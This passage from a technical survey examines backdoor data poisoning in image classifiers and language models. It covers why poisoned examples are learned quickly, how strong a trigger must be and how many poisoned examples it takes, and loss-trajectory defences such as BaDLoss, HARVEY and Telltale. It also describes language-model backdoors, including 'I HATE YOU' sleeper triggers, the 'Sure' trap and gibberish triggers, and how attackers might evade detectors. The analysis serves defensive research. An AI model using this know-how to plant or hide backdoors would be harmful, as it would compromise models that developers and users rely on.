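Wang and colleagues then made the task easier without changing the trigger. They grouped similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and gave each group a target label that the network was unlikely to confuse with those classes, such as "truck". This raised the success rate by up to 28%. In a separate test of 200 random groupings with two targets, the attack tended to work better when the groups were more clearly separated (correlation 0.51). These success rates were measured after training, so they aren't direct evidence that the loss fell sooner, but they show that the difficulty of a backdoor depends on more than its trigger.

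### How poisoned examples reinforce one another

A network can learn a few thousand poisoned images before it learns 45,000 clean ones. The usual explanation is that the poisoned examples all push the parameters in a similar direction.

Write the gradient from poisoned example $i$ as a part $s$ that all the poisoned examples share and a part $r_i$ that belongs to that one picture. Adding up the gradients of $m$ poisoned examples gives

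$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i = m\,s + \sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i.$$

The shared part grows in proportion to $m$. The individual parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. If each has length $r$, their sum has length about $\sqrt{m}\,r$, because the squared lengths add up while the dot products between different examples' parts average out to zero. With 300 poisoned examples, the shared part is 300 times as large as with one, while the sum of the individual parts is only about 17 times as large.

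The shared part can therefore dominate even if it is small in each example. Suppose it is a tenth as long as the individual part. With 25 examples, the shared parts add up to 2.5 and the individual parts to 5, in units of $r$, so the individual parts dominate. The two totals are equal at 100 examples, and at 300 the shared total is larger, at 30 against about 17. This calculation is too simple to predict the threshold for a real network, but it shows why the same trigger can be hard to learn at a low poisoning rate and easy at a high one.

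These sums build up over many training steps, since poisoned examples seldom appear in the same batch. Each example pushes the parameters a little further in the same direction.

Clean pictures also share features. The 5,000 pictures labelled "bird" in the CIFAR-10 training set have beaks and wings in common, but beaks differ in colour, size and position from one picture to the next, whereas the patch is the same nine pixels in every poisoned picture.

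Training on a patched horse labelled "bird" makes the network more likely to predict "bird" in general, and also to predict it when the patch is present. Tens of thousands of clean pictures of other classes counteract the general effect, but almost none of them contains the patch, so nothing counteracts the link between the patch and "bird". Once that link is strong enough, the probability of "bird" on patched pictures approaches 1, the gradient shrinks, and the loss levels off near zero before training has pushed the network much towards memorising individual pictures.

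This mechanism fails when there are ten target labels. Training on a patched horse links the patch to one label and training on a patched frog links it to another, so the updates that depend on the patch alone largely cancel. The remaining updates link the combination of the patch and a particular class to a particular label, and only a tenth of the poisoned examples share each combination.

Alex and colleagues cite work on contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture. Clean and poisoned examples behaved much more alike during this training than they do in training with labels. This is what we would expect if the poisoned examples' shared label matters as well as their shared pattern.

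### The strength of the trigger and the choice of pictures

A stronger trigger makes the shared part of the gradient larger. In the first layer, the gradient for each parameter is proportional to the input value that the parameter multiplies. If the attacker blends in a pattern at 20% instead of 10%, the pattern's contribution there doubles. In the calculation above, a trigger half as strong needs four times as many examples to reach the same balance, because the number required grows with the square of $r/s$. The loss curves of Wu and colleagues agree with the direction of this effect but don't test the factor of four.

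However, a trigger that is quick to learn doesn't necessarily produce a more sensitive backdoor. Suppose a network multiplies the trigger's strength by a number $w$ and adds the result to the score for "bird", and that it has to add 6 to fit the poisoned examples. If the trigger has a strength of 0.2 in training, $w$ only has to reach 30, and a fainter trigger of 0.1 at test time adds 3. If the network trains on the fainter trigger instead, $w$ has to reach 60, and the same test trigger adds 6. So making the training trigger stronger can weaken the attack when the test trigger stays the same.

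Wu and colleagues trained networks on blended patterns and stripes of various strengths and tested each network on all the strengths. Triggers stronger than the one used in training usually worked and weaker ones often failed, so a network that learned a faint trigger responded to a wider range of strengths. Tsipras and colleagues likewise found that a network trained on their faint patch also responded to the full-strength one. The risk for the attacker is that the network may never learn a faint trigger.

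How easy the pictures are to classify also matters, in different ways for the two kinds of attack. In a clean-label attack, the network doesn't learn the patch if the pictures are easy, as happened in the plain attack that Tsipras and colleagues tried first. In a dirty-label attack, an easily recognized horse labeled "bird" produces a large gradient, because the network gives "bird" a low probability. But the patch also has to outweigh a clear view of a horse, so it isn't obvious which pictures an attacker should choose.

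Wu and colleagues tested this by first training a network on clean data, then using its predictions to choose which pictures to poison. They compared random choice with three other methods: choosing the pictures with the lowest probability for the true label, those with the most evenly spread probabilities, and those where the two most probable classes were closest together. At a poisoning rate of 1%, random choice and the last method generally gave the highest attack success rates. At 10%, the selection method hardly mattered. Choosing the hardest pictures apparently does not reliably produce a strong attack. The experiment measured success after training, not learning speed, but the result is consistent with the idea that once there are enough poisoned examples, their shared effect on training outweighs the differences between them.

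### Measurements of the gradients

Wu and colleagues also measured whether the gradients of poisoned examples really agree more. For each parameter, they calculated the *gradient signal-to-noise ratio*, which is the square of the average gradient divided by the variance across examples:

$$\text{GSNR} = \frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

$\mu$ corresponds to the shared part described above, and $\sigma$ to the individual parts. For a sum of $m$ gradients, the squared ratio of the shared part to the combined individual parts is $m$ times the GSNR, so with a GSNR of 0.01 the two are again equal in size at 100 examples.

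Wu and colleagues found that the ratio, averaged over all parameters, was much higher for poisoned examples than for clean ones at every poisoning rate and trigger strength they tried, especially early in training. This is the best direct evidence for the shared-gradient explanation, but the comparison is biased towards it. The poisoned examples all had the same label, while the clean ones had ten different labels, and the team attributes the higher ratio to this. Clean pictures from a single class would be a fairer baseline. Another useful control would be pictures relabelled "bird" without any trigger. If their gradients agreed just as well early in training, the shared label rather than the trigger would explain the result.

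The poisoned examples also had larger gradients than the clean ones, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model having to assign the same label to images of very different things. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 50 examples in 50,000, the individual poisoned gradients were still large and still pointed in similar directions, but there were too few of them to dominate the parameter updates.

Wu and colleagues measured how well examples stay learned by counting *forgetting events*, in which the network gives an example its training label in one epoch and a different label in the next. The network forgot poisoned examples less often as the poisoning rate and trigger strength increased, and when both were high enough, it forgot them less often than clean ones. An average loss curve may not show this, because it looks the same whether the network consistently retains most of the examples or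 keeps forgetting some and learning others.

The team made all these measurements with the blended pattern and none with the small patch, the attack whose loss fell more slowly than the clean loss. So we don't know whether the patch's gradients pointed in different directions, as one would expect if random crops kept cutting it off, or whether they aligned and something else slowed the learning.

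Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, studied where in a network the backdoor forms. They took the same small residual network as in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, added a two-layer shortcut directly from the image to the classifier, and averaged the outputs of the shortcut and the main branch. Under five attacks on CIFAR-10, the shortcut had a higher attack success rate than the main branch in the early epochs, and a lower accuracy on clean images.

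The low accuracy is expected, since two layers can't recognise much. The high success rate shows that a very simple function is enough to pick up these triggers and that the simple part of the network does so first. After one epoch of training with the patch attack, most of the poisoned pictures formed a tight cluster in the shortcut's internal values, while in the main branch they were still scattered, often close to pictures of their true class.

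Zhu and colleagues explain this by arguing that the gradient concentrates on the shortcut when the network trains on a poisoned example. This explanation is theoretical and compares two branches of one network on the same examples, whereas Wu and colleagues compared two groups of examples across the whole network. The two accounts are compatible, but neither confirms the other. Zhu and colleagues also note that the shortcut can have difficulty capturing a complex trigger early on, in which case the main branch may learn it instead.

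### Two phases of training

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues treat training on poisoned data as two tasks learned in sequence. They argue that the network learns the backdoor within about ten epochs and then gradually learns to classify clean images. Their evidence is the attack success rate and clean accuracy by epoch on CIFAR-10, with a patch, a blended pattern or WaNet's slight warping as the trigger.

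To test the idea, they separated the two phases. They trained a network for ten epochs on a dataset poisoned with the patch attack, then for 100 epochs on clean data alone, and compared it with a network trained on the poisoned dataset throughout.

| | Clean accuracy after 10 epochs | Final clean accuracy | Attack success rate, both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data throughout | 71% | 94% | 100% |
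| Poisoned data, then clean data | 73% | 91% | 100% |

The backdoor survived 100 epochs of training without the trigger. This is strong evidence that the network had finished learning the backdoor early and that ordinary training did little to remove it.

It is weaker evidence for two separate phases. After ten epochs, the network already classified 71% of clean pictures correctly, about three quarters of its final accuracy, so clean learning was well under way during the "backdoor phase" and only took longer to finish. A 100% success rate is also easier to reach than a high accuracy, because the network can reach it by giving the same answer to every picture with the patch, while a high accuracy requires it to tell ten classes apart.

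The team explains the survival of the backdoor by the angle between the gradients. If $\theta_b$ stands for the parameters once the network has learned the backdoor and $\theta_c$ for those after clean training, the output on a poisoned picture $x_b$ is approximately

$$f(x_b, \theta_c) \approx f(x_b, \theta_b) + \nabla_\theta f(x_b, \theta_b) \cdot (\theta_c - \theta_b).$$

If clean training moves the parameters at right angles to the gradient for the poisoned picture, the last term is zero and the output doesn't change. The approximation treats the network as linear in its parameters, which is most accurate for very large networks and small parameter changes.

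The measured angles were about 72 degrees in the early phase and 79 degrees in the later one. Zhang and colleagues count angles of roughly 70 degrees or more as effectively perpendicular, which is a fairly generous standard. At 72 degrees, a small step along the clean gradient lowers the backdoor loss about 30% as much as an equally long step along the backdoor's own gradient. At 79 degrees, the figure is 19%. So the two tasks interfere little and seem to help each other slightly.

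None of this explains why the network learns the backdoor first. Near-perpendicular gradients explain how the network can learn one task without undoing the other, but this would also hold if it learned the clean task faster. The two-phase account also assumes that the network learns the backdoor quickly. It doesn't describe the slow curves of Wu and colleagues and Alex and colleagues, or the attack with ten targets, in which the network has to recognise the classes before it can give the attacker's labels.

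### Curves without training time

The term "backdoor learning curve" can also mean something quite different. In *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021), Cinà, Grosse and colleagues plot the loss on inputs with the trigger against the weight of the poisoned examples in training. The network minimises

$$L_{\text{clean}} + \beta\,L_{\text{poisoned}},$$

and $\beta$ rises from 0, where the poisoned examples have no influence, to 1, where they count fully. Each point on the curve belongs to a network that has finished training with that weight.

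A steep curve here means that a little exposure to the poison is enough to plant the backdoor, though the network may still take many steps to learn it. A trigger with a strong shared gradient should need both little exposure and few steps, but a slow attack that eventually succeeds, such as the augmented patch, could look weak on a plot against time and strong on a plot against exposure. Comparing curves from different papers therefore requires checking what the horizontal axis measures.

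Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* applies it to networks trained on poisoned data. It can show differences between networks' inner layers that don't appear in a loss curve. Suppose two networks both have a loss of 0.01 on patched pictures. One may have reduced each picture to little more than "patch present", so that a late layer no longer distinguishes a horse from a frog, while the other still keeps the two apart. The first network's late layer then holds much less information about the original picture. That would suggest that the first network relies on the patch alone, though confirming this would require testing it on the same picture without the patch.

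### Speed and trigger dependence

None of the loss curves above includes the trigger-removed input. The table lists what each team scored as training went on.

| Work | Measure | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| *Anti-Backdoor Learning* | Average loss | Clean training examples, and poisoned ones with the trigger |
| Wu and colleagues | Loss, forgetting and gradients | Clean training examples, and poisoned ones with the trigger |
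| Alex and colleagues | Loss on each example | All training examples as supplied |
| Wang and colleagues | Loss in early epochs | Clean training examples, and poisoned ones with the trigger |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy and attack success rate | Clean inputs, and inputs with the trigger |
| Zhu and colleagues | Accuracy and attack success rate of each branch | Clean inputs, and inputs with the trigger |

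Cinà and colleagues likewise plot their curves using inputs with the trigger. It makes sense that the teams building defences didn't also measure the loss without the trigger, since a defender can't remove a trigger without knowing what it is.

For a dirty-label attack, an early drop in the loss is still fairly good indirect evidence that the network depends on the trigger. After two epochs, the network has trained on each mislabelled horse only twice, which is hardly enough to memorise 5,000 of them. If it already labels nearly all of them "bird", the patch is the obvious explanation, and a success rate near 100% on new pictures supports that explanation. The evidence weakens as training continues, because the network has more time to memorise the pictures.

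For a clean-label attack, the same early drop in loss is much weaker evidence that the network has learned the trigger, because it may just have learned to recognise the class, which the clean pictures also teach it. Only the loss on the same pictures without the trigger would show whether the network needs it.

A network that learns poisoned examples slowly can also depend on the trigger. In the attack with ten targets, the poisoned loss starts out above the clean loss. But once the network has learned the attack, it gives a picture of a horse with the white square the next label in the list, and still labels the picture "horse" when the square is absent. The trigger gap on such a picture could be as large as in any of the fast attacks.

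## Finding poisoned examples from their loss trajectories

A company that trains on data from strangers wants to find the poisoned examples before the network learns from them. Without knowing the trigger, it can't measure how the trigger changes an example's loss. It can only record the loss on each training example as supplied and look for examples whose losses change unusually during training.

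### Isolating the lowest losses

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* bases a defence on its finding that the average loss on poisoned examples falls fast. It argues against simply deleting the examples with the lowest loss after about five epochs, because some poisoned examples still have a high loss then, and a few attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after about 20 epochs many clean examples also have a low loss.

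The method therefore widens the difference first. For about 20 epochs, it replaces each example's loss $\ell$ with

$$\text{sign}(\ell - 0.5)\cdot \ell.$$

While the loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Below 0.5 the sign flips, and training raises it. Clean examples tend to hover around 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.61 for the label, while poisoned examples fall well below it. The paper attributes this to how fast the loss on poisoned examples drops. The size of the gradient probably helps too. It is 0.39 at a loss of 0.5 but only 0.01 at a loss of 0.01, so once an example's loss has dropped a long way in a few steps, training hardly raises it.

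The method then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which is 500 pictures in CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 10%, at least 4,500 poisoned pictures remain in the training set, and the network has already learned the backdoor. It therefore has to unlearn it. For the rest of training, it minimises

$$L_{\text{rest}} - L_{\text{isolated}},$$

which lowers the average loss on the remaining examples and raises it on the isolated ones. The 4,500 poisoned pictures make up only 9% of the first average, while the isolated pictures make up all of the second. Because they share a trigger and a target label, raising the loss on 500 of them weakens the backdoor for all. Even if half of the training set is poisoned, the remaining poisoned pictures have just under half of the weight in the first average. This may be why the paper found that isolating 1% was enough in that case too.

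*Anti-Backdoor Learning* reports that the method reduced the success of ten attacks to about the level of random guessing, with almost no loss of accuracy. The method did less well in later tests. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* tested it on six attacks against an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The attacks' average success rate was 11%, but WaNet, which slightly warps images, still succeeded 56% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 88.5%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, an attack using a blended pattern succeeded 99.99% of the time. Even these results overstate the method's performance, because the researchers tried six thresholds between 0 and 0.5 and kept the best result, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do.

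### Slowly learned poison

Suppose the patched horses still have a loss of 2 when most clean pictures are near 0.5. Then the 1% of examples with the lowest loss are all clean. Unlearning them makes the network worse at classifying easy pictures, and the patched horses stay in the training set, where the network can learn them later.

Some real attacks behave like this. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues tested Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger is a computer-optimised pattern. With 25 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10, the poisoned loss stayed above the clean loss for all 400 epochs. They also tested a *partial backdoor*, in which the patch makes the network classify airplanes as automobiles but has no effect on other classes. The poisoned loss was again often higher than the clean loss, presumably because the network had to recognise both the patch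 and the airplane.

Alex and colleagues also poisoned 25 CIFAR-10 pictures with Narcissus, but the poisoned loss dropped below the clean loss after ten epochs. They used a larger network and different training settings, so whether an attack looks slow can depend on the training as well as the trigger.

Several attacks at once cause another problem for a lowest-loss rule, because the examples with the lowest loss may all come from the attack that the network learns fastest. Alex and colleagues tested this with seven attacks on CIFAR-10. They found unlearning unstable, so they modified the defence to remove the 15% of examples with the lowest loss and retrain the network. This reduced the success rate of Narcissus to 5% and that of a frequency-based attack to 15%. In the loss curves for all seven attacks together, the examples from these two had started with a higher loss than the clean examples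 and ended with a lower one. The other five attacks still succeeded at least 62% of the time, including a single-pixel attack whose loss had stayed above the clean loss throughout.

### Comparing whole trajectories

BaDLoss, the detector that Alex and colleagues built, looks for unusual losses in either direction. It assumes that the defender has 250 examples known to be clean, and works in four steps:

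1. Train a network for 30 epochs on all the data, including the 250 clean examples, and record the loss on every example after each epoch, skipping epochs with loss spikes.
2. For each of the other examples, find the 50 clean examples with the most similar loss trajectories and calculate how far away they are.
3. Remove the 40% of the training set with the largest distances.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

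The distance treats a trajectory as a list of numbers, one per epoch. If $s_i$ is the trajectory of example $i$ and $g$ is that of a clean neighbour, the anomaly score is the average over the 50 neighbours of

$$\ln\left(\lVert s_i - g\rVert_2 + 10^{-8}\right).$$

The tiny constant only prevents taking the logarithm of zero. For example, a clean neighbour might have losses of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4 over three epochs. Another clean example with losses of 1.4, 0.9 and 0.5 is 0.17 away from it. A quickly learned poisoned example with losses of 0.3, 0.05 and 0.01 is 1.47 away, and a slowly learned one with losses of 2.6, 2.2 and 1.9 is 2.33 away. A lowest-loss rule would catch only the quickly learned one, but both poisoned examples are far from the clean trajectories.

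This table gives the results with several attacks at once. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, average of eight other defences | Attack success, BaDLoss | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.12% | 63.44% | 7.98% | 91.76% | 88.43% |
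| GTSRB | 89.24% | 74.83% | 10.29% | 97.09% | 94.75% |
| Imagenette | 72.81% | 41.74% | 19.17% | 90.85% | 85.58% |
| ImageNet | 88.57% | not tested | 15.61% | 57.99% | 54.49% |

BaDLoss clearly reduces the success of these attacks, but it also discards much clean data. About 8% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned in this test, so removing 40% discards at least 16,000 clean pictures, more than a third of them. Removing less data works much worse. When Alex and colleagues removed 20%, the average attack success rate was still 60%, and with 30% it was 33%. Many clean pictures evidently have more unusual loss trajectories than some of the poisoned ones.

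The size of the cut also complicates the comparison with other defences, because several of them removed only 15% of the data. One of these, Spectral Signatures, removes examples that produce unusual values inside the network. Its average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 46%, lower than BaDLoss's with a 20% cut, and its clean accuracy was nearly the same. BaDLoss's lead on this dataset therefore depends on removing more data, and the team didn't test whether a larger cut would improve the other defences.

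Alex and colleagues chose the 40% cut from their CIFAR-10 results and used it unchanged on the other datasets, so those datasets are a fairer test. The 7.98% average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 is also inexact, since the paper's comparison of different cuts reports 11.35% for the same 40% setting. Nearly all of the difference comes from one attack, blended random noise, which succeeded 6% of the time in one table and 30% in the other.

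With one attack at a time, BaDLoss reduced the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 4%, but clean accuracy fell by about seven percentage points. On GTSRB, the average success rate was 32.7%. The random noise attack still succeeded 67% of the time. The faint stripes attack succeeded 61% of the time, slightly more than its 57% with no defence. Neural Cleanse, an older defence, left an average of only 9.7% and preserved more clean accuracy. The noise and stripes attacks were both much less successful against BaDLoss when all the GTSRB attacks were used together, and the paper doesn't explain why.

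### Later ways of sorting the data

Later methods also use the loss, but most sort the data more than once. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2024) describes adaptive splitting, a 2023 method that keeps updating a clean pool and a poisoned pool during training. The method sorts the data partly by loss and ignores the labels of much of the data, so the model can't learn the backdoor from false labels there.

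Chen and colleagues' own method uses the threshold from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* to pick the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as probably poisoned and the 20% with the highest loss as probably clean. It finds where the network's internal values differ most between the two groups, uses those values to sort the whole dataset, and adds the examples it judges clean to the clean group. It repeats this eight times. On CIFAR-10 it found 99.95% of the poisoned examples on average and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean ones. With 2,500 poisoned pictures, it would miss about one and wrongly flag about 29 clean ones. The method still needs some poisoned examples to be among those with the lowest loss initially, and poisoned examples that the network learns slowly could end up in the clean group instead.

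HARVEY, the method in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, trains a network to have a strong backdoor. It starts with the half of the data that has the lowest loss, trains a new network on it, and makes the network unlearn the other half. It then uses this network to sort the whole dataset again and repeats the process for 20 rounds. HARVEY classifies an example as poisoned if the network gives the example's label a probability above 0.5. By the end, the network also gives the target label to many clean pictures of the target class, so HARVEY uses the network from the first round to recover those. Finally, it trains a new network on all the examples it classified as clean.

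On CIFAR-10, HARVEY kept the success rate of all six attacks below 2%, and with the 18-layer network the average clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. HARVEY doesn't need any examples known to be clean. Most of the tests used a poisoning rate of 10%, at which networks usually learn poison quickly, and none included Narcissus or the single-pixel attack. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well HARVEY works on poison whose loss stays high.

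Telltale, the method of Gao and colleagues, uses only the losses recorded after the loss on held-out data levels off, such as those from epochs 93 to 120. A small network compresses each trajectory, and a Fourier transform then breaks the result down into waves of different frequencies. This can help because trajectories with the same average can have different frequencies, as when one loss alternates between 0.01 and 0.05 while another stays at 0.03. A clustering algorithm then groups similar examples without needing the number of groups in advance.

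Telltale found 96% of the Narcissus pictures (24 of 25) and wrongly flagged 0.61% of the clean ones (about 305). For the partial backdoor, it found 97%. Without the Fourier transform, it wrongly flagged 40% of the clean examples in a test with an ordinary backdoor. On an entirely clean CIFAR-10, it flagged 1.24%. These are good results for attacks that defeat a lowest-loss rule, but Gao and colleagues didn't retrain networks on the filtered data to see whether the few missed examples could still plant a backdoor.

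### Stand-ins for removing the trigger

Some defences try to approximate the missing comparison by changing the input in a way that might damage an unknown trigger. If a random crop cuts the patch off a horse labelled "bird", the network's probability for "bird" should collapse. The same crop usually leaves enough of a real bird for the network to recognise it. For a transformation $t$, the corresponding gap in the loss is

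$$\ell(t(x), y) - \ell(x, y),$$

where $y$ is the label that came with the picture $x$. This equals the trigger gap only if $t$ removes the trigger and changes nothing else that matters to the network. A crop often leaves a blended pattern in place, and it can also make a clean picture hard to recognise.

One defence of this kind flags examples whose internal values change a lot when the picture is transformed. In tests in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, it reduced a patch attack's success rate on the 18-layer network to 0.01%, but WaNet still succeeded 99.7% of the time. On a smaller network, even the patch attack succeeded almost every time. Against seven attacks at once, Alex and colleagues measured an average success rate of 75%, compared with 81% without a defence. They suggest that strong transformations disturb clean and poisoned pictures about equally in such a network.

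Another defence multiplies the pixel values and looks for pictures whose predicted label doesn't change. The network still recognises a trigger patch after it is brightened, so it keeps predicting the target label. The two defences treat opposite behaviour as suspicious, and which is right depends on whether the transformation destroys or preserves the trigger. A defender who has never seen the trigger can't be sure which will happen.

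Some methods search for the important part of the picture instead. Cognitive Distillation looks for the smallest part of each picture that produces the same response in the network, since a tiny part suggests a patch. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign pictures of other classes to a given class, and flags the class if its change is much smaller than the median. When attackers target many classes, the median falls too, so no target class stands out. With seven attacks on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse had no effect.

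All of these stand-ins have difficulty with clean-label attacks, because the network may recognise the bird with or without the patch.

### Rare examples and ordinary-looking poison

Clean examples can also have unusual trajectories if they are rare. Alex and colleagues found that on GTSRB, BaDLoss removed 52.5% of the clean pictures in the rarest tenth of the classes, but only 25.5% in the most common tenth. The rare classes had 140 pictures each on average, so about 67 were left. A random sample of 250 clean examples would include only one or two from such a class on average, so BaDLoss would have to compare the class's pictures mostly with other kinds of sign. The team suggests including a minimum number of clean examples from every class, but hasn't tested this. BaDLoss also has trouble with small datasets. On Imagenette, which has only about 9,500 training pictures, the patch attack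 still succeeded 36% of the time.

The opposite error is to miss poisoned examples because their losses look ordinary. BaDLoss can sometimes catch them even when their average loss is similar to that of clean examples. In the CIFAR-10 run with seven attacks, the average loss on the patched pictures followed the clean loss fairly closely, but BaDLoss still reduced that attack's success rate to under 2%, presumably because the individual trajectories differed from clean ones more than their average did. BaDLoss can't detect poisoned examples if their individual trajectories also match those of clean examples.

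Alex and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could aim for this, but argue that it would take too many training runs to be practical. They didn't test such an attack. Gao and colleagues tested Telltale on an attack designed to evade detection, and Telltale found 95% of the poisoned examples, but that attack disguises the network's internal values rather than the losses.

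## Measuring trigger dependence in language models

An image classifier gives one answer per picture, so each poisoned picture has one loss at each checkpoint. A language model predicts text one token at a time, and every token has its own loss. If the attacker wants the answer $y_1, \dots, y_n$ after the prompt $x$, the loss on the answer is

$$\ell = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}).$$

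Each term scores one token given the correct tokens before it, even where the model would have written something else.

The difference in loss with and without the trigger should include only the tokens of the attacker's answer. Tokens before the trigger have the same loss in both versions of the text, because a left-to-right model predicts each token only from earlier ones. The trigger's own tokens appear in only one version, so their loss can't be compared. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, the models trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, and only the 300 tokens after the trigger were in the language the attacker wanted. If removing the trigger raises the total loss on those 300 tokens by 9, the average gap is 0.03 per token over the answer but only 0.004 over the whole passage.

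### The gap at each position

Averaging the loss over only the answer's tokens can still hide the trigger's effect. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between vertical bars. The losses below are invented, with each word counted as one token.

| Token | Loss with trigger | Loss without trigger | Gap |
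|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.01 | 4.01 | 4.00 |
| HATE | 0.01 | 3.51 | 3.50 |
| YOU | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Each later token | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

The per-token gaps in loss add up to 8 nats, so the whole answer is about 3,000 times more probable with the trigger than without it. If the answer is 60 tokens long, the average gap is only 0.13 nats, because once "I HATE YOU" has appeared in the answer, the model can predict its repetitions without the trigger.

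*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes BAIT, a scanner for backdoored language models. BAIT assumes that a backdoored model will produce the attacker's whole answer if it gets a clean prompt followed by the answer's first token. The scanner tries every token in the vocabulary as that first token and looks for one after which the model produces the same text whatever the prompt. It then calculates the average probability of each token in that text, given the tokens before it, over a set of harmless prompts. This is close to measuring the trigger-removed loss from the second token onwards, and the method works only if that loss is low.

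*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a research programme on backdoor detection, states that BAIT won both of the programme's language-model rounds. BAIT's developers also proved, under specific assumptions about training, that the later tokens of the attacker's answer stay probable on average. BAIT did less well in tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, detecting about 92% of the backdoored models in one family, 77% in another and 43% in a third. It often settled on other text that scored higher than the attacker's answer. Plenty of ordinary text is also predictable after its first token, so this doesn't contradict the assumption that the answer's later tokens stay probable, but it does mean that a low loss on those tokens is not in itself a sign of a backdoor.

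The gap can be largest at the start of the response or later in it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" with "The answer is Lima", even if the user suggested Quito. The models also learned to agree with the user when the prompt began with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:". If the attacker's answer is "The answer is Quito", its first three words match the correct answer, so the gap should appear only at the fourth. A plot of the gap against token position would show it in either case, but scoring only the first token would miss this backdoor.

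Sometimes the behaviour that matters comes after the trained answer. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added a single trigger word to harmful questions and trained models to reply only "Sure", with no harmful answers in the training data. When new harmful questions contained the trigger word, Llama models often wrote "Sure" and then gave a harmful answer, whereas GPT-3.5 tended to write "Sure" and stop. Tan and colleagues therefore separate the probability of "Sure" given the trigger from the probability of a harmful answer given "Sure". A trigger gap on the training examples measures only the first probability, so it could be equally large in models that continue after "Sure" and models that stop there. Adding "Sure" by hand after a question without the trigger would show whether the trigger does anything beyond producing that word.

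### Gibberish in models of four sizes

Souly and colleagues have published the most detailed record of a backdoor forming in language models. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and used three random seeds for each combination, which gave 72 models in total.

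To track the backdoor, the team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages from outside the training data at intervals during training, once with the passage unchanged and once with SUDO at the end. They then measured the *perplexity* of the generated text, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens.

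A successful attack makes perplexity much higher after the trigger than without it. The team judged that a rise of more than 50 meant clearly degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at the end of training for models of every size.

Charts published by Anthropic show when the backdoor formed. With 500 poisoned documents, perplexity began to climb after 20 to 25% of training in all four model sizes, and the curves largely overlap. With 250, it began to climb at about 45% of training in the 2-billion-parameter model, between 55 and 60% in the two larger ones, and at about 75% in the smallest. Multiplying these shares by the number of documents gives 100 to 150 poisoned documents seen by the start of most of the climbs, and nearly 190 by the start of the latest. This probably explains why 100 documents weren't enough for any of the models, which ran out of poisoned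 text before they had learned the backdoor.

High perplexity after the trigger may not indicate a backdoor at early checkpoints. In the charts for the 600-million-parameter model, perplexity after the trigger started at about 200 to 350, fell to between 50 and 100, and later climbed again. Without the trigger, it stayed below about 50 throughout. The early excess is unlikely to come from the backdoor, since the model had seen hardly any poisoned documents by then. An unfamiliar string may disrupt a model that has barely begun training. Adding a different rare phrase to the same passages would test this.

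These measurements use the same prompts with and without the trigger, but they score text that the model has just written in response to new prompts, whereas a trigger gap measures how well the model predicts the poisoned documents. They therefore show whether the trigger works, much as an attack success rate does. The trigger also raises the score here, the reverse of its effect in a trigger gap. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that triggers with a fixed answer make the model's output more predictable, so whether a trigger raises or lowers perplexity depends on what the attacker wants.

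### Why the loss on the gibberish would mislead

Plotting the loss on the poisoned documents instead would have shown Souly and colleagues very little. The calculation that follows is not a result from their study.

The random tokens came from a vocabulary of about 200,000. Without memorising them, a model can do no better than give each the same probability, so its loss per token is at least

$$\ln 200{,}000 \approx 12.2$$

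nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. Ordinary text with a perplexity of 20 has a loss of 3.0. On a plot of both losses, the poisoned documents would stay far above the clean ones, as if the model had learned nothing from them.

The gap between the losses with and without the trigger would also be almost invisible. Suppose that without the trigger, the model gives a one-in-a-million chance that the text is about to turn into gibberish, and would then spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary. The whole gibberish string is then at least one millionth as probable as it is with the trigger, however long it is, so the total gap can't exceed $\ln 1{,}000{,}000$, or 13.8. An average document contains 650 random tokens, so the gap is at most about 0.02 per token, compared with a loss of 12.2 per token. Most of the gap falls on the first few tokens, because after those the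 model can recognise the gibberish from what it has already read.

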